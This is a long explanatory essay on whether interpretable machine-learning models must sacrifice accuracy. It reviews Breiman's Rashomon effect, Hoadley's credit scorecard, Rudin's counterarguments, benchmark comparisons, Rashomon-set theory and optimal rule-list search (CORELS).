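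| Diabetes | 8 | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |

The forest was more accurate than the single tree on every dataset, but the size of the difference varied widely. On the diabetes data, the forest would classify about eight more of the 768 patients correctly. The proportional gain was largest on the shuttle data, where the forest would make one mistake instead of nine in 14,500 test cases. The single tree did badly on the letters and digits.

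On the digits, however, a tree had little interpretability to lose. Each feature is the brightness of one pixel in a 16-by-16 image of a handwritten numeral. The brightness of pixel 137 means almost nothing to a reader, so a tree of any size that splits on such features fails Lipton's test of decomposability.

Forests also did well against other methods. An earlier project, whose results Michie helped to edit, had ranked 18 kinds of classifier on four of these datasets. The forest would have come first on all four, and the next best method had an average rank of 7.3. But Brad Efron, a Stanford statistician whose comments appeared alongside Breiman's paper, warned that new methods always look better than old ones. He wrote that a researcher can easily "inadvertently cheat" by choosing favourable examples or putting less effort into "the dull old standard".

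### The Rashomon effect

Breiman also doubted that people learn much about the world from a readable model, even one that fits well. He used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models of the same kind have about the same error, close to the lowest possible. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a violent incident but give very different accounts of what happened.

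Suppose a researcher has 30 features and wants the best linear model that uses five. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them fit within 1% of the best. Breiman illustrates this with three such equations. Two of them share only one feature, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other, and the third shares none with either. A researcher would normally publish the best-scoring equation and say its five features are the ones that matter, but with slightly different data she might have published another equation and named five others.

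Trees and neural networks behave the same way. Breiman found that removing a random 2% or 3% of the cases could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions that predicted about equally well.

The effect limits what anyone can conclude from reading a model, but it doesn't show that readable models predict badly.

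### Accuracy first, understanding afterwards

Breiman knew that doctors preferred logistic regression because they could interpret it. He thought they should instead want accurate information about how features relate to outcomes, which a model that predicts poorly can't reliably provide. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why."

He demonstrated this on the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Each record had 19 features. Predicting that every patient would survive is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest 12.3%.

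Breiman then asked which features mattered. The usual method with logistic regression is to divide each coefficient by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and look for the largest results. This picked out features 7 and 11, but a logistic model with only those two had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everybody. For the forest, Breiman instead shuffled the values of one feature among cases that a tree had not trained on, and measured how much the error rose. This picked out features 12 and 17. A forest given either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both was no better, because they are highly correlated.

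The example supports Breiman's advice, since the more accurate model led him to the more useful features. But it also weakens his dilemma. When he put feature 12 alone into a logistic regression, the error was 15.7%. The simplest model he tried was thus more accurate than the logistic model with all 19 features, and about five patients in 155 behind the full forest. (He had used all the patients to choose feature 12, so its score may be slightly flattering.)

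In a second example, from *Random Forests*, Breiman predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. The forest's error was 4.1% with all the votes and 4.3% with only the fourth. A forest given a single yes-or-no feature can only apply one short rule, so the complex method had led to a one-line model that predicted almost as well. This doesn't always happen. On the diabetes data, the error was 29.7% with only the most important feature and 23.1% with all eight.

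The understanding that comes afterwards is also limited. Shuffling measures how much one forest relies on a feature. Bruce Hoadley, another commentator on Breiman's paper, pointed out that an equally accurate black box could probably be built from other features, in which case the omitted feature would have no importance. The Rashomon effect therefore applies to black boxes as well as to readable models. D'Amour (2021) notes in *Revisiting Rashomon* that the effect can make it hard to draw conclusions from a fitted model or to automate decisions with one. Breiman's paper had suggested averaging many models to make the results more stable, but he conceded in his reply to the commentators that "importance" still had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

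The British statistician David Cox objected to making accuracy the goal. People often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Held-back cases cannot test such a prediction, and Cox thought it risky to make one without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed about such predictions. The pneumonia project had to make them, using data on patients in hospital to predict what would happen to patients at home.

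### A scorecard that beat a neural network

Hoadley's main reply was a counterexample from Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company where he worked. The company, now known as FICO, had been building scorecards since the 1960s. Its engineers turned raw records, such as a customer's last 12 monthly bills and payments, into characteristics that a person could understand. One was the number of times in the past six months that the customer had been more than two months behind. They divided each characteristic into ranges and gave each range a weight.

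A typical scorecard used about 15 characteristics. Hoadley had 36 available and fitted logistic regressions with different numbers of them. To his surprise, every model with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on the test cases, and he recognised this as Breiman's Rashomon effect. He kept the smallest of these models, with 27 characteristics and 162 weights, and called it the Fat Scorecard.

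Hoadley expected to improve the Fat Scorecard by adding interactions, meaning adjustments for groups of customers in which a characteristic had a different effect. Nothing he tried made any difference. The Fat Scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had earlier trained on the same data. It still beat the traditional thinner scorecard on test data from one, two and three years later, so its extra weights had not merely captured the quirks of one year's customers.

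Hoadley cautioned, "I cannot claim that this would work for every data set." He gives no error rates and does not say how much work had gone into the neural network. Efron's warning applies here with the roles reversed, since the scorecard was the new method being compared with an established neural network.

The case separates simplicity from interpretability, which Breiman treated as one idea when he wrote of "simplicity (interpretability)". The Fat Scorecard was far simpler than the network and no less accurate. It was also nearly twice the size of an ordinary scorecard and more accurate, yet a person could still check its labelled parts one at a time.

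The 162 weights show exactly how the company scores a customer, but they are weak evidence about which habits lead to default. Only one was statistically significant, and Hoadley called the ranges of uncertainty around the weights useless.

Breiman replied briefly that keeping a model interpretable was "a sellable item" for clients who like to know what is going on, but that developments in the field indicated Fair, Isaac's method was an exception. He offered no credit data, but described a money manager who picked stocks with large neural networks. The manager explained the networks to clients by fitting trees to their inputs and outputs and showing clients the trees, which "keeps them happy". Breiman argued that in credit rating too, accuracy came first and interpretability could be "finessed".

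That answer may satisfy clients who want reassurance, but it does not address Hoadley's point that Fair, Isaac sometimes could not use a scorecard until lawyers and regulators had approved it. The lawyers and regulators needed to examine the model that would score people, not a tree fitted to imitate it.

### Whether Breiman tested the best readable models

A quarter of a century later, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took Hoadley's side in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). She argues that Hoadley's result was the norm and that Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity because his idea of a simple model was too narrow. For Breiman, simple models were linear models and CART trees. A linear model has to give each extra year of age the same effect, which Rudin considers wrong for every medical or criminal-justice problem she knows. CART, like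 ID3, chooses one split at a time without looking ahead, so it may miss a more accurate tree of the same size. The B for prediction is therefore a grade for CART and not for all trees of that size. Rudin grants that nobody could have searched for better trees on the computers of 1984.

This objection is logically sound, because Breiman showed that two kinds of readable model were less accurate than random forests and concluded that readable models in general are. How much his results would have changed with better readable models is a separate question, and the answer differs between trees and additive models.

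For trees, the gain in accuracy from searching for the optimal tree looks small. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared CART with a program that searches all trees up to a given depth for the one most accurate on the training data, using a separate check to choose the tree's size. Over 109 datasets, with both methods limited to three, four or five questions per case, the optimal trees were on average 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate. But CART with no depth limit did marginally better than the optimal trees with five questions, using trees about five times as large.

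Breiman mentions no limit on the depth of his trees, so the second comparison is probably the closer one. It suggests that replacing his trees with optimal ones would have raised their grade for interpretability more than their grade for prediction. The evidence is indirect, because van der Linden and colleagues did not test forests. They also excluded datasets with more than two classes or more than eight numerical features, and so excluded the letters dataset, on which Breiman's trees had been much less accurate than forests.

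Additive models are the stronger part of Rudin's case. A single curve for each feature is often not enough to match the best black boxes, and Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) note a significant gap in accuracy in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*. Their GA2M models, which add a few terms for pairs of features, came close to the black boxes on many datasets and sometimes beat them.

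Those models came after Breiman's paper, but simpler additive models already existed. Hoadley recommended them in his reply, and Breiman had published a method for fitting curves of this sort with Jerome Friedman in 1985. A lack of computing power may explain the missing trees, but it doesn't explain why Breiman left out additive models.

Rudin also limits her claim to noisy problems, in which the recorded features do not fully determine the outcome. For example, one of two patients with identical records may die while the other lives. Her example is a project to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could discuss the logistic model, and their comments helped Rudin's team find faults in the data. Rudin argues that noise leaves many models about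 equally good, and that some of them are likely to be simple. She thus uses the Rashomon effect, which Breiman had used to argue against interpreting simple models, as a reason to expect that accurate simple models exist.

Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks have proved superior on problems without much noise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a chair. Her reply therefore doesn't refute all of Breiman's argument, and his table roughly fits her division between noisy and less noisy problems. The forest gained least on diabetes, where even the best model was wrong about a quarter of the time, and far more on letters and digits, which a person can usually identify with confidence. This division differs from the one between tabular data and images, since the letters dataset is a table with 16 numerical features.

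It is also hard to tell in advance which kind of problem one has. Someone who fitted only a single tree to the letters would have seen an error of 12.4% and might have blamed smudged or ambiguous print. The forest's error of 3.4% shows that most of those mistakes came from the limits of the single tree. On the diabetes data, the forest's error of 24.2% suggests, but does not prove, that the eight features do not allow much better predictions. Anyone who plans to use a readable model therefore has good reason to train a black box on the same data as well, to find out how much accuracy the readable one is missing.

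## Measurements of how much accuracy interpretable models give up

To learn how much accuracy readable models usually cost, researchers compare them with black boxes on many datasets:

1. Choose the datasets, and decide which models count as interpretable.
2. Split each dataset into training cases and test cases.
3. Tune every model on the training cases. Most methods have settings, such as the maximum depth of a tree, and badly chosen settings make a model predict worse than it could.
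4. Score every model on the test cases, and subtract the readable model's score from the black box's.
5. Summarise the differences, usually as an average or a count of wins.

Every step in measuring the loss of accuracy can bias the result. Researchers tend to find a larger loss if they accept only tiny models as interpretable, or if they tune the black box for weeks and leave the interpretable model on default settings. The datasets may be easier than real problems, and an average can hide a few very large losses, as it did in a well-known early comparison.

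### Rules with a single feature

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested how well a model can predict from one feature. Holte's program, 1R, builds a rule from each feature. For each value of the feature, the rule predicts the most common outcome among the training cases with that value. The program keeps the rule with the fewest training errors. On Quinlan's dataset of 14 Saturday mornings, the rules for outlook and humidity would each make four errors, so 1R would pick one of them at random.

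Holte compared 1R with C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, on 16 datasets, averaging the accuracy over 25 random splits of each. The table shows ten of them. The last column gives the share of the tree's improvement over a constant guess that the one-feature rule keeps:

| Dataset | Always guessing the most common outcome | One-feature rule | Tree | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 54.5% | 73.4% | 73.6% | 99% |
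| Votes in Congress | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 99% |
| Mushrooms | 51.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 97% |
| Soybeans (four diseases) | 36.2% | 81.0% | 97.5% | 73% |
| Lymph system | 56.7% | 70.7% | 77.5% | 67% |
| Glass | 35.5% | 53.8% | 63.2% | 66% |
| Underactive thyroid | 95.2% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 51% |
| Chess endgame | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% | 33% |
| Hepatitis | 79.4% | 76.3% | 81.2% | none |
| Breast cancer | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% | none |

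Over all 16 datasets, the rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the trees. Holte calls this average misleading, because the chess and soybean data account for more than half of it. Without them the average gap is 3.1 points.

The chess data are Shapiro's pawn endgame, described by 36 features. All but one of these have only two values, so nearly every one-feature rule can only sort the positions into two groups. The soybean data come from Michalski's project. With these data, a one-feature rule can predict only as many diseases as its feature has values. For the version with 15 diseases, Holte calculated that such a rule could score at most 86%, about 11 points below Michalski's learned rules.

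A small difference in accuracy can also be a large difference in error rate. On the thyroid data, the rule is only two percentage points less accurate than the tree, but it makes three times as many errors (2.8% against 0.9%). *In Defense of C4.5*, a reply to Holte, argues that such differences are significant even though they are small in absolute terms.

On hepatitis and breast cancer, 1R did worse than always predicting the same outcome and the tree did barely better, so the gap between them is small mostly because neither learned much. The breast cancer records came from Ljubljana, like those Michalski's group had used, so the 68% that Michalski's two rules scored was probably no better than predicting the same outcome for every patient.

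The statistician David Hand later examined datasets from the public collection at the University of California, Irvine, the source of most of Holte's datasets. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Hand found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of potentially much more complex ones. By the measure in the table, 1R, which uses a single feature, passes 90% on only six of Holte's 16 datasets.

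Holte's experiment compares small models with larger ones and includes no black box, since people can often read C4.5's trees too. The trees were also less complex in use than they looked, because a typical case needed only 2.3 tests, although the longest paths averaged 6.6.

### Logistic regression against machine learning in medicine

Medical researchers have often compared logistic regression, their traditional method, with black boxes. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome. They left out papers that introduced a new method. This reduces the danger, which Efron had pointed out to Breiman, that researchers favour their own inventions.

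From 58 of the studies they extracted 282 comparisons of AUC, and they checked each for five signs of bias:

- The researchers tested the models improperly, for instance by choosing settings with the help of the test cases, or did not explain clearly how they tested them.
- They used the data to pick out promising features for one model but not for the other.
- They treated numerical features differently, such as by cutting age into ranges for only one model.
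- They offered the two models different features.
- They corrected for a rare outcome in only one model.

Christodoulou and colleagues counted a comparison as low-risk only if it clearly had none of these problems. They measured differences in the log odds of the AUC. The last column below converts the results into the AUC that machine learning would reach where logistic regression scores 0.75, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

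| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Lead of machine learning, in log odds | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |

Machine learning was ahead only in the comparisons that showed signs of bias. That doesn't prove that bias produced the lead, because the comparisons with and without those signs involved different patients and problems. But the testing was flawed or unclear for at least one model in 48 of the 71 studies.

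The machine learning group behind the 0.00 result included single decision trees, which did worse than the group's other methods, so black boxes alone would presumably have come out somewhat ahead. On the other hand, only seven studies investigated whether their logistic models needed nonlinear terms, so some of those models may have been less accurate than they could have been.

The studies were also typically small, with medians of 1,250 patients and 19 features. Some researchers expect machine learning to have an advantage when there are very many features. In the 23 comparisons with more than 100 features, the median difference in AUC was −0.005, but all 23 had a high risk of bias.

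AUC depends only on ranking, so doubling every risk in the flu model would leave its AUC unchanged, even though every prediction would then be far too high. In 56 of the 71 studies, the researchers did not discuss whether the predicted risks were right.

### Ninety datasets and a limit of seven parts

In 2022 a team from the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp measured the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They used all 90 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection, and tested each model on a quarter of the cases.

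The team judged interpretability by size, allowing decision trees with at most seven leaves, sets of at most seven rules, and logistic regressions with at most seven coefficients. The number seven comes from psychological research on how many items people can hold in short-term memory.

The black boxes included random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines that separated the two outcomes with a curved boundary. The team also trained trees, rule sets and logistic regressions without a size limit, and counted those with more than 50 parts as black boxes.

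The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The cost of interpretability on a dataset is then

cost = (F1 of the best black box − F1 of the best small model) / (the higher of the two)

For example, if the black box scores 0.80 and the small model 0.76, the cost is 5%.

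The best black box beat the best small model on 62 of the 90 datasets, or 69%. The difference in accuracy was small on most datasets, but the black box won by a very large margin on a few, and the small model was far ahead on a few others. Sorted by this difference, the datasets form an S-shaped curve, nearly flat in the middle and steep at both ends, so an average would describe the extremes badly.

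INSEAD Knowledge's popular account of the research, *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, reverses the meaning of the paper's main figure. It says that an explainable model could be used "without sacrificing accuracy" for almost 70% of the datasets. In the research paper, the black box was more accurate on 69% of the datasets, though many of the differences were small enough for a user to ignore.

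The count of 62 may be somewhat too high, because the team picked the best model of each type by its score on the test cases. Holte had shown that this can inflate a method's measured accuracy. When he chose among 1R's rules by test accuracy instead of training accuracy, 1R's average accuracy rose by 3.6 points. On a dataset of 57 labour negotiations, it rose from 71.5% to 87.4%.

Both sides had this advantage in the 2022 study, but the side with more candidates gains more from it. The study compared three kinds of small model with between three and six kinds of black box. If three small models and six black boxes are all equally good, a black box will score highest two times out of three.

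Luck of this sort doesn't explain the whole trade-off. When the team compared individual methods across all the datasets, the random forests, neural networks and support vector machines did significantly better than the small trees, rule sets and logistic regressions.

The limit of seven is a bigger reason for caution. Hoadley's Fat Scorecard, with its 162 weights, would have counted as a black box, and the study included no additive models. It therefore measures how much accuracy is lost by keeping a model small enough to hold in mind. Requiring only that each part be readable could lose much less.

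The team related how much accuracy interpretable models gave up to standard properties of the data. The models gave up more where a straight boundary separated the two outcomes poorly, and less where more of the recorded information was irrelevant to the outcome. Such noise hurt the accuracy of both types of model, but it hurt the black boxes more. Oddly, the team advises trying a black box when the data are complex and noisy, although by their own analysis noise makes a black box less worthwhile.

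### Additive models, and stronger black boxes

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common methods on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned both groups extensively, using 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. An earlier comparison on 12 datasets, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also found modern additive models competitive.

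"No strict trade-off" means that a more accurate model is not always less interpretable. Interpretable models can still be less accurate on particular datasets. Obster, for example, studied bicycle traffic in four cities and found that the more interpretable models tended to predict worse.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from the Penn collection. It shows that the choice of interpretable model can matter a great deal, but it can't measure the accuracy trade-off because it includes no black box.

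When the task was to predict a number, the best method was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a program that fits GA2M models. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, came close behind. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom. A study that used linear models as its only interpretable models would therefore exaggerate the loss of accuracy.

On yes-or-no tasks, the EBM was only slightly ahead, and the results of most other methods overlapped. The 2022 study used only such tasks, so leaving out additive models may not have distorted its results much.

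The same comparison shows how much a model's settings can matter. Mathias Kraus and colleagues introduced IGANN, an additive model built from small neural networks, and reported that it could beat the EBM. In the larger comparison, the EBM usually came out ahead. The results probably differ because Kraus and colleagues did not let the EBM use pairs of features.

Studies also define "interpretable" differently. The 2026 comparison allows trees up to six questions deep, which can have 64 leaves, about nine times the limit in the 2022 study. Its interpretable models also include one that stores all the training cases and predicts from the most similar ones. A reader can look up the cases behind any one prediction but has no compact model to read.

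A dataset's properties also don't reliably predict which readable method will do best. In the 2026 comparison, a random forest trained on such properties predicted the differences between methods fairly well for numerical outcomes but mostly failed for yes-or-no outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, the practical advice is to train several models and compare them.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker where the outcome depends on many features in combination. For example, suppose a light is on when an odd number of three switches are up, and every combination of switch positions is equally common. Knowing the positions of one or two switches still leaves a 50% chance that the light is on. A GA2M model uses at most two features at a time, so it does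 no better than guessing. A decision tree with eight leaves can represent the pattern perfectly, so a different kind of readable model still works here.

Black-box models for tabular data have meanwhile improved. A pretrained tabular model is a neural network already trained on many other tables. The user supplies the training cases along with the new cases, and the network can make predictions without updating its weights.

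Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* says that in December 2025 the advice would have been to use these models only for very small datasets. In 2026 they stood level with boosted trees and tuned neural networks on a benchmark of datasets with up to 150,000 rows. (Boosted trees are sums of many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.)

In February 2026, AIMultiple, an industry research site, found that pretrained models did best when data were limited. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, was the only one that consistently won on large numerical datasets. New pretrained models are still being released, and they can be fast. In June, AIMultiple timed one of them, TabPFN-3.5, at an average of 4.3 seconds per dataset split.

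These results make the older estimates of the trade-off less certain. The 2022 study did not test boosted trees or pretrained models, so the loss against today's best black boxes could be larger than the study measured. Pretrained models are also strongest on small datasets, where additive models had looked particularly competitive. But the benchmark that Mindful Modeler discusses left out even logistic regression, so it doesn't measure how much less accurate an interpretable model would be than the black boxes it ranks.

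### Images, speech and text

For images, speech and text, the gap is plainly large, as Breiman's results on handwritten digits had already suggested.

The light switch example helps explain why. A chair can appear anywhere in a photograph, in dark or light wood, so the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence of a chair. The evidence lies in how thousands of pixels relate to one another. An additive model that uses one or two pixels at a time misses nearly all of it, and a tree that tested enough pixels would be far too large to read.

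Rudin has argued that a simple model can usually match a black box if people design better features for it by hand. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) reply in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that researchers tried this for decades in image recognition and language processing without adequate results. Neural networks succeeded because they learned their own features.

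Crook and colleagues point out that nearly everyone can understand language, yet people have found it very hard to turn that skill into features a computer can use. They think large language models improved with size because predicting the next word requires subtle patterns that no one can state simply. They infer this from a long record of failure, which doesn't prove that a readable model of language is impossible, but nobody has built one that performs nearly as well as a large language model.

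Most tabular data avoid this difficulty because a person has already interpreted what they saw. In the soybean data, someone looked at each plant and recorded whether its stem had a canker. A model given a photograph of the plant would have to find the canker first. So the small accuracy losses on tabular data depend partly on work that people did before training.

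## Why small accurate models often exist, and how to find them

In the benchmarks, readable models lost little accuracy on most tabular datasets. Rudin and colleagues at Duke University have tried to explain why, and to predict when a good readable model is likely to exist before anyone searches for one. They begin with the Rashomon effect, Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well.

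### The Rashomon set

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned Breiman's observation into something measurable. Choose a class of models *F*, such as all decision trees that ask at most seven questions per case. Let *L*(*f*) be the training error of a model *f*, and let *f*\* be the model in the class with the lowest training error. For a chosen margin θ, the Rashomon set is

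{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ }

If the best model has an error of 20% and the margin is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class with an error of at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class that is in this set. For example, if 1,000 of 100,000 models are in the set, the ratio is 1%.

*F* can contain both interpretable models and black boxes. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines the trade-off as arising when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The more accurate models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is interpretable.

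Semenova and colleagues first calculate this chance for an artificial case, in which the simple models are a random sample of the whole class. With a ratio of 1%, each simple model has a 99% chance of being outside the Rashomon set. The chance that 526 simple models are all outside it is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. With a ratio of 0.1%, it takes 5,156 simple models to be equally confident that at least one is in the set.

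### From many good models to a simple one

Real simple models are not a random sample, so the main argument replaces chance with distance:

1. Choose a measure of the distance between two models, such as how much their predictions differ.
2. Assume that every good model has a simple model within some distance δ.
3. Assume that similar models have similar losses. (Loss is any measure of how bad a model's predictions are.) Good models then fill whole regions of the class instead of being isolated points.
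4. Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ, meaning one model and everything within δ of it. The simple model near the centre is inside the ball, so it is also in the Rashomon set.
5. If the set has room for five separate balls, it contains at least five simple models.

Take a model with a single weight between 0 and 10, and call it simple if the weight is a whole number, as in a scorecard. No weight is more than 0.5 from a whole number, so δ is 0.5. Suppose the best weight is 3.4, with a loss of 0.20, and the margin is 0.01. The size of the Rashomon set then depends on how quickly the loss rises as the weight moves away from 3.4:

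| Rise in loss per unit of weight | Rashomon set | Rashomon ratio | Loss of the best simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.9 to 3.9 | 10% | 0.208 (weight 3, in the set) |
| 0.10 | 3.3 to 3.5 | 2% | 0.240 (weight 3, not in the set) |

The wider set is one unit across, so it would contain a whole number whatever the best weight was. The narrower set is too small to guarantee this, though it would have contained 3 if the best weight had been 3.05. A large Rashomon set can therefore guarantee that a good simple model exists, but a small one can also contain such a model.

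The guarantee has four premises, and three of them depend on the dataset:

| Premise | Does it need checking on each dataset? |
|---|---|
| Similar models have similar losses | No. It depends on the loss. Squared error qualifies if predictions are bounded. A count of errors does not, since a tiny change in a risk estimate can turn a "no" into a "yes". |
| Every good model has a simple model nearby | Yes, although mathematicians have proved it for some pairs of classes. |
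| The Rashomon set has room for a ball of that size | Yes. |
| A low loss in training means a low loss on new cases | Yes, with test cases. |

The second premise becomes harder to satisfy as features are added. Semenova and colleagues cite a result about models that divide the cases into a fixed grid and make one prediction per cell. To halve the guaranteed distance from a smooth function of *d* features, the grid needs 2ᵈ times as many cells, which is twice as many for one feature and 1,024 times as many for ten. For a photograph with thousands of pixels, the grid would need far too many cells for the guarantee to be useful.

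The third premise is hard to check directly because measuring a Rashomon set can take a lot of computing. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect check that needs less computing, which is to train several standard methods on the data. If the methods all do about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a readable model.

They also found the same pattern in all 52 public datasets they examined. As they allowed more complex models, the lowest training error fell at first while the Rashomon ratio stayed level or grew. Then the error levelled off and the ratio fell. The turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

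In these theorems, "simple" means only that a model belongs to a smaller class. The theorems do not establish whether people can read the models in that class.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise in the outcomes, whether from chance or mistakes in the records, helps explain why Rashomon sets are often large.

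A short calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose that chance reverses each yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ. A model's error then becomes

new error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × old error

With ρ = 20%, an error of 10% becomes 26% and an error of 15% becomes 29%. The better model's lead shrinks from five percentage points to three, so with a margin of three points, the Rashomon set now includes the worse model.

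Semenova and colleagues describe a longer path, which also involves the analyst's choices:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. For a model with error *e*, the variance is *e*(1 − *e*), so in the example it rises from 0.09 to 0.19 for the better model.
2. More variable errors allow a bigger gap between training error and error on new cases. The main term in their bound on this gap grows with the square root of the variance, so here it rises by almost half.
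3. An analyst who tests models on held-back cases notices the gap and switches to simpler models. In four real datasets, adding noise reduced the depth of tree that this kind of testing selected.
4. A larger share of the models in a simpler class are good, because making a class more complex adds bad models faster than good ones. The researchers proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it in 19 datasets.

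In another experiment, they reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted the small trees in each Rashomon set. On average, the number rose as they added more of this noise. Data on re-arrest and credit, which were already noisy, had more good trees than cleaner data such as car ratings.

The third step is the familiar argument against overfitting, and it depends on the amount of data as well as the noise. The bound on the gap shrinks as the number of training cases grows, so a complex model may still be worth using on a noisy problem with millions of cases. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

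The source of the noise also matters. If the reversed outcomes reflect real chance, such as whether a released prisoner happens to find a job, the better model's lead really is three points. If they are clerical errors, the better model is five points better at predicting what happened, and the faulty records make its lead look smaller.

Noise in the features can also favour simple models. Lin and colleagues describe a special case in which the outcome depends on a patient's true state, but the data contain only an imperfect measurement of it. If the true state and the measurement are normally distributed with correlation *r*, the component of degree *k* in the relationship shrinks by a factor of *r*ᵏ. With *r* = 0.7, the straight-line component keeps 70% of its size, the quadratic component 49% and the cubic component 34%. Noise therefore weakens the curved components more than the straight-line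 one, although a purely quadratic relationship stays quadratic.

We should therefore expect readable models to lose little accuracy on re-arrest or credit data, where people with identical records often have different outcomes. Hoadley's scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network, which fits this expectation. Image data has little noise, so the advantage of a complex model is easier to see.

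But a simple model can lose little accuracy even when the data has no noise. On the mushroom data, Holte's one-feature rule was nearly as accurate as a perfect tree. The large loss on images also requires the second premise in the table to fail, meaning that no simple model of the pixels comes close to a good complex one.

In 2025 Rudin put the conclusion more strongly, writing that the Rashomon effect makes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability vanish. She adds the condition that simpler models must be able to approximate the complex ones well, and the claim is wrong without it. For example, large image networks trained from different random starting weights can be about equally accurate, so many good models exist, but there may be no readable model close to any of them.

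### Why the best small tree is hard to find

A good small model may exist even if no one can find it. CART and ID3 can miss the best tree, and searching for it exactly is computationally hard, as *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) showed when computers were far slower.

They considered trees that identify an object through yes-or-no tests, using as few tests as possible on average. Their proof starts from a puzzle already known to be hard, which is to choose triples from a given collection so that every object appears in exactly one. They turned the puzzle into a tree problem by allowing one test for each triple ("Is it one of these three?") and one for each object ("Is it this one?"). The lowest conceivable average comes from a tree that removes three objects at a time, and such a tree exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method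 for finding the best tree would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems in the same family, called NP-complete problems. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of any of these problems quickly.

The proof concerns the worst case, and real datasets can be much easier. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the usual form of the modern search, which is to find the model that minimises

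share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × size

Size is the number of leaves in a tree or rules in a list. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

RiskSLIM, a similar solver for scorecards, searches for the best whole-number points between −10 and 10. Rudin reports that it can handle a moderate number of features within minutes, and warns that rounding logistic regression coefficients instead tends to give less accurate scorecards. Other programs find the best small trees in seconds or minutes, and some list every tree in the Rashomon set so that an expert can choose the one that makes the most sense.

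### How CORELS discards most rule lists

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, a program that finds the best rule list. For predicting re-arrest, it had about 122 possible conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". These conditions can form 1.8 million different lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five.

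The search builds lists one rule at a time. Once a rule has matched a person, later rules cannot change the prediction, so any mistakes made so far are permanent. This gives a minimum score for every list that starts with the same rules:

minimum score = share of all cases already wrong + λ × number of rules so far

Suppose λ is 0.005 and the best list found so far has three rules and an error of 33.5%. Its score is 0.335 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.350. Now suppose two other rules already get 34.2% of all cases wrong. Every list that starts with them scores at least 0.342 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.352, so the program discards them all, including 1.7 million lists of five rules. Three further checks remove many more:

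- **Rules that match too few people.** If a rule matches less than a share λ of the cases, deleting it would improve the score. Here a rule has to match at least 32 of the 6,217 people in the training data.
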